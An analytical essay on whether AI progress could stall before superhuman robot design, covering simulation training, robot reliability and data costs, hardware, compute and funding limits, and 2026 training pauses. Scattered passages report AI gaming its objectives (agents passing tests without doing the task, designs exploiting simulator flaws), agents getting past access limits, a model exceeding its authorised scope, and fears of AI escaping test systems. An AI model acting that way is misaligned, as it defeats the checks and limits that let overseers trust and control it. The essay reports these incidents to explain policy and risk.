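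Toby Simonds (2025) connected language models to a flight simulator and asked them to design high-powered amateur rockets that would reach a set altitude or land at a chosen point. The general-purpose models knew the basic engineering but were poor at using simulation results to improve a design, and they performed worse than human experts. Simonds then trained a small model by reinforcement learning in the simulator, and it beat both the larger models and the experts. Today's general-purpose models are much stronger than the ones he tested, so his result is better evidence of the value of training in simulation than of what AI can do now.

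General models have come a long way since then. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 designed three electronic devices, but they never went through thermal or full electrical tests, which would matter a great deal for a robot.

A robot hand would be harder to design than any of these. The hand and its control software have to suit each other, so if a finger is made longer, the software may have to learn a new grip before anyone can judge the change. There is also no single score for a hand's quality. One that grips 10% harder and costs 15% more might be better for a shipyard but worse for a bakery. A fair test of robotics design would give an AI system and a human team the same brief, budget and workshop, then run both hands on the same job for a year. By then, several newer models would have replaced the one being tested.

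### Why skill at code may not carry over

Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, most of them failures, so the cost of checking each one matters a great deal.

Suppose a training run requires 100,000 graded attempts. If each attempt is a program that takes ten seconds to test, 1,000 computers can grade them all in about 17 minutes. If each attempt is instead a gearbox that costs $2,000 to build and takes three days to test, grading them all on 1,000 test rigs would take 300 days, and the gearboxes would cost $200 million.

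Simulation can close much of this gap, but how much varies widely by field. Electronics is closest to code, since engineers already check a circuit thoroughly in software before they pay a factory to make it. A rocket's path and a linkage's motion are also fairly easy to calculate. Wear, grit, loose cables and soft materials are harder to simulate, and they cause many of the failures in a machine that handles objects all day.

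Training also tends to produce solutions that exploit mistakes in the simulator or scoring rule. In the 1990s, the computer artist Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures and rewarded them for moving quickly. Some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. An AI trained in simulation to design robots might similarly produce hands that exploit a flaw in the simulated friction and drop objects in a real factory. Code has this problem too. METR checks its results for agents that pass the tests without doing the task, and human reviewers examine the suspicious cases.

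### Narrow training and wider transfer

If each skill needs its own practice, AI companies will have to add capabilities one training environment at a time. An environment is a set of practice problems with tools and a way to score the results. Examples include Simonds's rocket simulator and a collection of faulty programs with tests.

Recent progress partly fits this description. The METR update that reported continued exponential gains also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement in coding to the tools around the models, such as software that runs and verifies their code. Such tools help most where an answer can be verified.

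On this account, a company that wanted superhuman robotics design would need environments for motors, gears, sensors, materials, assembly and factory planning, and others in which all of these interact. Building them would be slow, but each would help, so progress would probably slow down. It would plateau only if some essential part of the work had no usable environment and human engineers couldn't do that part themselves.

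There is also evidence that skills spread beyond the tasks used in training. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed widely. Scores on different tests also tend to rise together, which the Capabilities Index relies on. Newer models are also improving at designing evaluations, a task with no quick automatic check. METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

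This evidence doesn't prove that skill at coding transfers to designing machines, because a company may have trained its models directly on many of the fields in which they improved. Outsiders usually can't tell whether an improvement came from transfer or direct training, because AI companies don't publish full lists of their training environments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks that are hard to check will remain difficult to establish.

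Partial transfer seems to best explain the results so far. General ability lets a model make a reasonable first attempt at an unfamiliar problem, and practice with feedback then makes it good at that kind of problem. For robotics design, this would mean that models become useful for most tasks fairly soon, then improve more slowly at whichever tasks can only be tested on physical hardware.

### Earlier claims of a plateau

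In August 2025, two weeks after GPT-5's release, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* whether AI was about as good as it would get for a while. GPT-5 had disappointed many users, and thousands of them signed a petition to bring back an older model. Newport argued that it disappointed them because pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, had stopped producing large gains. Companies had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared this to tuning up a car after the manufacturer has run out of ways to build a better one, and he expected small improvements.

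The improvements were large. On METR's estimates, the best horizon went from 3 hours to about 12 in the next six months, and the leading score on Epoch's index had risen by 24 points by November 2026. Marcus had told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. By October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. The researchers said they would trade a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. They work for a company that sells these agents, but 30% is still a lot to give up for a small improvement.

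Newport was right that the source of progress had changed, but he wrongly assumed that post-training could add only a little. Marcus makes a similar distinction when he says his earlier essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", was about the limits of pure scaling. Making models larger may well have brought diminishing returns, but that was weak evidence of a limit on AI, because developers had another method ready, as processor makers did when clock speeds stopped rising.

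Other sceptics in early 2025 expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for the kinds of task that models had practised, but to bring little benefit where success is hard to verify. They also expected longer tasks to require steeply rising amounts of training. One of them bet that time horizons would level off before eight hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 suggested that this was wrong, although its interval extended down to 5 hours. The estimate of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview is stronger evidence against it.

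The claim about tasks that are hard to verify is still unsettled, and it is the most relevant to robotics design. If it is right, scores for software and mathematics will keep rising while scores for research judgment and mechanical design stay nearly flat. AI's improvement at designing evaluations is evidence against this, but that evidence covers only one kind of task, rated by METR's own staff over a single year.

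## Robot trials and the limits of robot hardware

A robot can fail because its control software commands the wrong movement, or because its body is too weak, clumsy or fragile to make the right one. Better AI might fix the software quickly, but a better body also takes materials, parts and months of testing. Robots may therefore improve more slowly if their bodies are the main limit.

### What robots could do in 2026

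*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed how well robots performed 14 tasks. Picking varied items in a warehouse and inspecting things underwater were in full commercial use. Food delivery and carrying people around large buildings were at the pilot stage. In controlled conditions, robots could sort packages, fold basic laundry and tidy a bedroom. They could do only parts of five other tasks, including cleaning a kitchen and connecting the cables inside a computer. Progress had barely begun on the last two tasks, cooking simple meals and assembling flat-pack furniture. The best furniture robot held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

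Robots do best when they only have to move around. A robot can be ten centimetres off course as it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The results for handling objects vary widely:

| Task and developer | Success rate | Time taken compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | 1.7 times as long |
| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | About 95% | 4 times |
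| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | About 5 times for simple items |
| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | 83% | 5 times |
| Folding jeans and other hard items (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | At least 10 times for jeans |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, it would do nearly seven hours of a person's work each day.

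Reliability is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind released its newest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that the model's success rate in laboratory tests was 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's. In the Mercedes-Benz trial, humanoid robots using the model picked car parts out of bins and arranged them in trays, succeeding 96% of the time. If that is the rate for each part, only 44% of 20-part trays would be entirely right. At 99.9% per part, 98% of trays would be. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult.

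Robots also do worse at unfamiliar tasks. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, tested its model π0.7 on new tasks and in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report in *π0.7* that the model often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks it has practised. The rate is 60% to 80% for new tasks, or for practised tasks on a robot that has never done them. They note that it is hard to be sure which tasks are really new because there is so much training data.

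Some reported success rates are much lower. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index. Success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports that one version of its model succeeded 75% of the time at four household jobs, such as putting away shoes, in unfamiliar places. On RoboDojo, a hard set of simulated tasks, the company's model succeeded 14% of the time, the best result of any model in the comparison.

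### How a camera image becomes a movement

Most of the best robots for handling varied objects use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. π0.7 works like this:

1. Its developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can tell a fridge from an oven before it has ever controlled a robot.
2. They train it on recordings of robots and people doing tasks, many of them made by a person steering the robot.
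3. In use, the model receives pictures from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "open the fridge door".
4. A smaller network attached to the model produces the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and then the model produces a new set from fresh pictures. If a cup starts to slip, the robot can therefore react about half a second later.

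The network in the fourth step learns by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture of a demonstrated movement *a* and random numbers *ε*:

x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ε

Here τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To generate a movement, it starts from pure noise and takes five equal steps in the direction it predicts. For example, if a joint should turn to 10 degrees and the random starting value is 40 degrees, a perfect network would lower the value by 6 degrees at each step.

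This method helps when there are several good ways to move. A robot can reach past a cup on the left or the right, but a network that learned only the average of the demonstrations would steer it down the middle and knock the cup over. Starting from random numbers lets the network produce a movement to one side instead.

General-purpose AI models are also becoming useful for controlling robots. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a contest in simulated household chores. The team assigned 14 tasks to an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, which could solve some that the team's robot model couldn't. Anthropic has tested general models as supervisors that decide whether to accept a robot model's proposed movements. Supervision still slightly lowers the robot model's overall performance, but the best supervisors lower it much less than earlier ones did, and they help with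 tasks that the robot model can't do alone. So at least some of the progress in general AI carries over to robot control.

### The shortage of robot data

Language models could learn from text on the internet, but no similar source of data exists for movement. Steering a robot through a task is slow, and each hour of recording requires both a robot and a person. Xiaomi partly avoided this problem by having people carry handheld grippers with cameras around homes, shops and factories. It collected more than 100,000 hours of recordings, and an AI model labelled them in about two weeks.

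For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens of text in 2024. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 750 million hours to read it all, which is 7,500 times the length of Xiaomi's recordings. This is only a rough measure of the gap, because an hour of video and movement contains different information from an hour of reading.

Xiaomi's experiments allow another estimate. The company trained versions of its model on different amounts of data and tested them on the four household jobs. The success rate was 26% with no movement recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. The failure rate therefore fell from 47% to 25% over three doublings of the data, or by about 19% per doubling. If that pattern continued, the requirements would be:

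| Success rate | Hours of recordings | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | 400,000 | $8 million |
| 95% | 4 million | $80 million |
| 99% | 800 million | $16 billion |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the data, which covers four tasks and one model size. A model twice as large reached 79% on the same recordings, so more data isn't the only way to improve. But the table shows why Rao might expect the last few per cent to be hard. Collecting enough data for robots to succeed nine times out of ten looks affordable, but getting them to almost never fail looks very expensive unless they learn more from each hour.

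Robots can probably learn more from the same amount of data, because people do. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours and can load the dishwasher in a stranger's kitchen. Teenagers have also learned by touching things and trying tasks themselves, but the comparison suggests that today's learning methods waste much of their data.

Physical Intelligence already avoids some waste by training its π0.7 model on failed attempts as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. In one test, the model trained with labels kept improving as the company added poorer recordings, while a version without labels could get worse. Removing the most varied fifth of the data hurt the model much more than removing a random fifth. A person can also talk π0.7 through a new job, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company then uses those spoken steps to train the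 model to do the job alone, without new recordings of movements.

Robots can also practice in simulation, which now looks more useful for fine motor control than Inference Magazine expected. It had predicted that simulation would help much more with planning and coarse movements. Google's general model Gemini 4 Argon built thousands of simulated exercises for Gemini Robotics 2.5, which can tie a bow and handle a pipette, though it's unclear how much of that skill came from simulation.

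Inference Magazine also pointed out that researchers need real robots to test a better robot model. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that someone has to put everything back in place after each attempt. The number of attempts needed to compare models grows quickly as robots get better. Distinguishing a model that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 98% of the time takes about 2,300 attempts with each. At five minutes an attempt, that is about 190 hours per model for one robot, or two days for four robots working around the clock. This makes research more expensive, but a company with enough robots doesn't have to wait long for results.

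### Brooks's case against learned dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, thinks that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay of September 2025, argues as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept the important information. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.
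2. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. So a robot can't become dexterous by learning only from videos and hand movements.

Brooks supports the third step with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip.

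Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who prefer humanoids.

The experiment shows that touch makes people much faster, but the woman still lit the match. She took four times as long as usual, which is about normal for a robot. But she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the force in her muscles, so she had more information than a robot that relies entirely on cameras.

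The best reply to Brooks comes from his colleague Benjie Holson, who devised household challenges that he thought robots would need better hands and senses to complete. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's developers got robots to turn a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors by giving them more demonstrations.

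But Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of only about 52% across Physical Intelligence's attempts at Holson's challenges. The robot with the key took five times as long as a person, and nobody showed it opening a different lock. Amazon's Vulcan warehouse robot, which has a sense of touch, works at close to human speed, and roboticists put the reliability of such warehouse systems above 99%. Vulcan's job is simpler and its surroundings are designed for it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of touch. Still, Brooks seems to be wrong that robots need touch to do tasks like Holson's at all, though he may well be right that they need it to do them quickly and reliably.

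Even if Brooks is right about that too, the missing data would not be a permanent barrier. He describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a person's glove, so that the recordings include touch as well as movement. Engineers can work on the lack of good touch sensors with or without AI.

### Strength, wear and batteries

Robot hands are also weak. Inference Magazine, citing an article from Construction Physics, says an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow hand 4. The magazine also mentions two other robot hands, which have 17 and 94 touch sensors.

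Brooks adds that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups. Google's Mercedes-Benz trial used a hand with five fingers and 22 independent movements. This may be a sign of change, but a successful trial doesn't show how long the fingers last.

A robot's durability affects its cost as much as its skill does. Suppose a hand costs $5,000, wears out after 100,000 grips and makes one grip every ten seconds. It would last 278 working hours, so replacing it would cost $18 for each hour of work, about as much as many workers earn. If the same hand lasted two million grips, the cost would fall to 90 cents an hour, so a designer could make a robot worth buying without making it more intelligent.

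Batteries limit mobile robots. Rivière and Denain say that the best four-legged robots run for two hours, while wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours but cope badly with rough ground. A legged robot that worked 20 hours a day would need ten charges a day, so a battery that lasts 1,000 charges would wear out in 100 days. Robots on a production line can avoid this by plugging into the wall, but robots on a building site mostly can't.

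Brooks also doubts that robots will get cheap the way computers did. Chip makers cut costs by shrinking transistors, but a robot that lifts a crate has to be big enough to lift it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that today's robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might fall fourfold. That 75% fall is far smaller than the 97.5% fall that would follow if robots got cheaper with production as solar panels did.

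Brooks's limit applies only to savings from shrinking the machine, though, and there are other ways to save. A family car costs about $20 a kilogram. At that rate, a 60-kilogram robot would cost $1,200. The humanoids in Rivière and Denain's review cost between $13,500 and $130,000. Precise motors and gears will always cost more per kilogram than car doors, but most of a humanoid's present price isn't for metal and plastic. Larger factories and simpler designs could probably cut the price by more than a factor of four.

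### Separating the software from the body

A reader of Inference Magazine's essay suggested a useful way to tell whether a robot's hardware or software is at fault. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours. If a person can do a job by steering the robot and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the software needs work. The reader argued that after a true intelligence explosion, AI would steer robots at least as well as people, so robotics would become no harder than building machines that people can operate remotely.

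Physical Intelligence has run something close to this test. It trained π0.7 to fold shirts with small, light arms, then tried the model on a pair of much larger, heavier industrial arms that had never been used to fold laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators who knew the small arms but had never folded shirts with the large ones succeeded 80.6% of the time.

On this task, the software did about as well as a skilled person on a first attempt. The operators would probably have improved with practice, so the result doesn't measure the most the arms could do. Operators may also fail because of poor remote controls, which usually convey little or no sense of touch.

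Whether software or hardware limits a robot seems to depend on the job. Simple grippers can already tidy a bedroom, so better software would help most there. A robot that had to pull heavy cable all day would need a stronger, more durable hand, however good its software was. This supports Inference Magazine's claim that perfect control of today's robots would automate some valuable jobs but not all physical work. The share of jobs that could be automated this way is unknown.

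### One design cycle for a robot hand

An AI that could design better robot hands would still have to test whether they worked. Suppose a team wants a hand that survives two million grips. The times below are illustrative because published measurements are hard to find. The third column assumes an AI designer that thinks far faster than people and has a well-equipped workshop.

| Step | Human team | AI designer | What sets the pace |
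|---|---|---|---|
| Model the fingers, motors and sensors | 8 weeks | 2 days | Thought |
| Simulate grips, loads and heat | 2 weeks | 2 days | Thought and computing power |
| Build the prototypes | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | Machining, moulding and delivery of parts |
| Test them on real tasks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | Physical trials |
| Wear them out | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | Physical trials |
| Find the causes of failure and redesign | 3 weeks | 3 days | Mostly thought |
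| Total | 30 weeks | About 13 weeks | |

The wear test takes seven weeks because a machine that grips once every two seconds needs 46 days of nonstop running to reach two million grips. Engineers can shorten such tests by gripping harder or heating the parts, as long as the harsher test causes the same failures as normal use. Some failures can't be sped up much. For example, a rubber fingertip may harden after a year in the air, no matter how often it has been used.

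Almost unlimited thinking speed makes each cycle only about 2.3 times as fast. Needing fewer cycles could save more time. If the human team needed ten cycles to get a good hand, it would take almost six years. The AI designer would take two and a half years for ten cycles, but only one year if better predictions let it finish in four. It could also build 50 different hands in each cycle, or start on the next version before the last one had worn out.

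An AI designer could also speed up some of the trials. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* that Gemini 4 Argon watches videos of failed attempts, works out what went wrong and helps researchers try fixes in simulation and on real robots. New hands may also need less retraining than they used to. When π0.7 moved to the industrial arms, it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited those arms better than the tilted grip people had used on the small ones.

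A clever designer might avoid the hardest problems. Brooks describes how online shops began to use soft packages that suction cups can lift easily, so nobody needed a robot with fingers for that job. An AI system that redesigned the product, the packaging and the robot together could find many more shortcuts like this.

Entirely new parts would take longer. Inference Magazine describes projects funded by ARIA, a British research agency, to replace the motors and gears in today's robots. One team is developing a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle when current passes through it, but it still needs a very high voltage. AI could suggest better recipes for the material, but it would need data from laboratory experiments. The magazine concludes that AI would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them, and that building and testing them would then set the pace. The rubbery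 material supports this conclusion, although a pace of one good robot hand a year would still be much faster than today's.

### Whether slow tests would stop AI from improving

These limits would mainly delay the physical effects of AI, since a system's ability can keep growing while its designs wait for wear tests. But slow tests could also slow the growth of that ability, because a designer learns from its failures. Running many projects at once would reduce this problem. An engineer whose design cycles take 30 weeks completes about 70 of them in a 40-year career. An AI company with 1,000 hardware projects, each completing four cycles a year, could train one model on the results of 4,000 cycles every year. Lessons that build on one another would still have to be learned in sequence, but the company would soon have data on far more kinds of failure than any person has seen.

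Paying for that many workshops would require confidence that the robots will sell, and without that funding, progress could nearly stop rather than just slow down. Robot control may face a similar risk. In the data table, each further doubling of recordings removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures, so progress in control would nearly stop if companies stopped expanding their collections before they found better learning methods.

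The trials of 2026 show no sign of a plateau yet. Xiaomi's model was still improving with more data at the largest amount the company tested, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 was more successful and faster than its predecessor. Good evidence of a plateau would be several generations of models that had much more training data and better robot hands but did no better in unfamiliar kitchens than π0.7 does now.

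## Limits on chips, power and money, and deliberate pauses

AI could also stop improving for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to design a robot. Developers might run out of chips, electricity or money, or people might halt development because AI had become dangerous. The timing of a halt may depend on what AI can do by then, but the timing of a shortage does not.

### How long chips, power and money can keep growing

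The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a little faster than the 4.5-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation as it did the year before. The largest data centres now need almost a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. In November 2026, Epoch said these trends appeared set to continue through 2030.

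Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Companies have made their runs about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a run that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake them. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies used more chips to make up the difference.

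Larger data centres also take longer to build. xAI finished Colossus, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as more typical, and four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion. If a company waited to see whether each data centre was worthwhile before ordering one ten times larger, and each took three years to build, its computing power would grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Companies can avoid the wait by ordering early, but then they risk money on models that nobody has trained yet. So far they have kept up the pace. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

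AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless concludes that supplies of hardware, energy, data and investment can keep growing until 2030. It lists chip or energy shortages, a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for an earlier slowdown. Computing power was already scarce in September 2026, when OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because existing customers were using so much of it.

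OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that if this means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow from threefold a year to 2.5-fold. Three more years at that rate would take OpenAI alone to about 190 gigawatts in 2030, or around 40% of the average electricity use of the United States today. Supplying that much power would be very hard, although better chips will do more computation per watt.

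Money may run out even earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If spending kept tripling, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029, about 17 times what Anthropic raised in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining computation. A comment on another post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts fairly fast growth until 2029–2031 and little more than the gains from cheaper hardware after that.

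### What a shortage would do to progress

Suppose companies stop raising their budgets and chips improve slightly more slowly than they do now, so training computation grows 1.3-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithms still became three times as efficient each year, growth in effective compute would fall from 15-fold a year (5 × 3) to about fourfold (1.3 × 3 = 3.9). A thousandfold gain would then take about twice as long.

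Algorithms might not keep improving at the same rate, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence and derive that the number of doublings in time horizon is proportional to the number of doublings in computation. If computation grew 1.3-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would double only 16% as often, so a time horizon that had doubled every four months would then double about every two years. The third row of the table applies the same reduction to algorithms.

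| | Computation, yearly | Algorithms, yearly | Effective compute, yearly | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | 5-fold | 3-fold | 15-fold | 2.6 years |
| Only computation slows | 1.3-fold | 3-fold | 3.9-fold | 5.1 years |
| Algorithms slow too | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.56-fold | About 16 years |
| Computation stops growing, algorithms continue | None | 3-fold | 3-fold | 6.3 years |

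Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. But their model assumes there will be no software intelligence explosion. Computation and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so we can't tell from past data what would happen if only one of them slowed, and the paper adds only limited experimental evidence. The truth probably lies between the second and third rows. A shortage would cause a plateau only if computation almost stopped growing and algorithms couldn't improve without that growth.

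The effect on robotics design depends on when the shortage begins. Suppose that AI reaches human-level software engineering at the start of 2027 and that growth in computation slows at the start of 2030. If going from there to superhuman robotics design would take three years at the recent pace, AI gets there just before the slowdown. If it would take five, two years' worth of progress remains in 2030. At the pace in the second row, that would take about four years, so AI would finish in 2034 instead of 2032. At the pace in the third row, it would take about 12 years, until 2042. If AI reached human-level software engineering only in 2031, the slowdown would begin before the interval did.

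A shortage of money could be less of a coincidence, because investors might give up on AI that earned too little. They showed no sign of doing so in late 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence about the next five years.

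### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, after its agents got past their access limits. In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research. The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

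The second pause, in September, covered OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI resumed training them on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

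Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, pushing the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay, and the company says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it to improve the next generation.

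Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is small for the field as a whole, because if time horizons double every four months, six weeks is about a third of the time they take to double. Other companies may not wait. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration.

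### Calls to slow down and the US government's response

Employees of the leading AI companies made the first large appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask for an immediate pause. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported its launch on 28 July, and the statement later listed 1,386 signatories.

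In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Soon afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

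President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the rejection to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China, and describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI rules. But at the end of September Trump signed an accord with the companies on internal controls and outside auditors, and called it morally binding.

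The government has since followed up on the accord without slowing AI development. In October Trump set up a task force on superintelligence under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After the task force met the companies in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord.

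Both companies had asked for more on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law that would slow it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out two of its main parts:

- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
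- Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds.

The first rule would slow progress. If each generation of models takes six months, a 90-day wait extends that to about nine, and ten generations take about seven and a half years instead of five.

The second could cause a plateau, because it has no fixed end. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* makes a similar proposal. It would also limit how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limit could rise as safety methods improved, but would stay where it was if they didn't improve enough. The British government's AI Security Institute said in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times'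 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Why a halt could fall inside the interval

Fear of AI may well peak after AI matches human software engineers but before it becomes superhuman at designing robots. The abilities that worried people in 2026 were breaking into computer networks, escaping from test systems and helping to build better AI. All three depend on skill with software, which AI is acquiring well before it can design robots, so if these fears prompted a halt, it could well come during this period.

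The halt might still allow superhuman robotics design. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Because perplexity measures general ability, a company might stay within such a threshold and still train a specialised model on motors and gears, as Simonds did with rockets. The halt would prevent superhuman robotics design only if the work needed more general intelligence than the threshold allowed, or if regulators also limited specialised models.

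### What would make a halt last

A lasting halt would need agreement among rivals. Fudan University describes a proposal under which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together if compliance could be verified effectively, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. The same problem arises between countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American models' answers and from methods that have already worked, so they would have less to copy if American developers slowed down.

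ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably keep its lead. This is a good argument about a slowdown, but it doesn't apply to a permanent stop. If American companies never trained a better model, Chinese companies would eventually pass them, and AI would progress from human-level software engineering to superhuman robotics design, but late.

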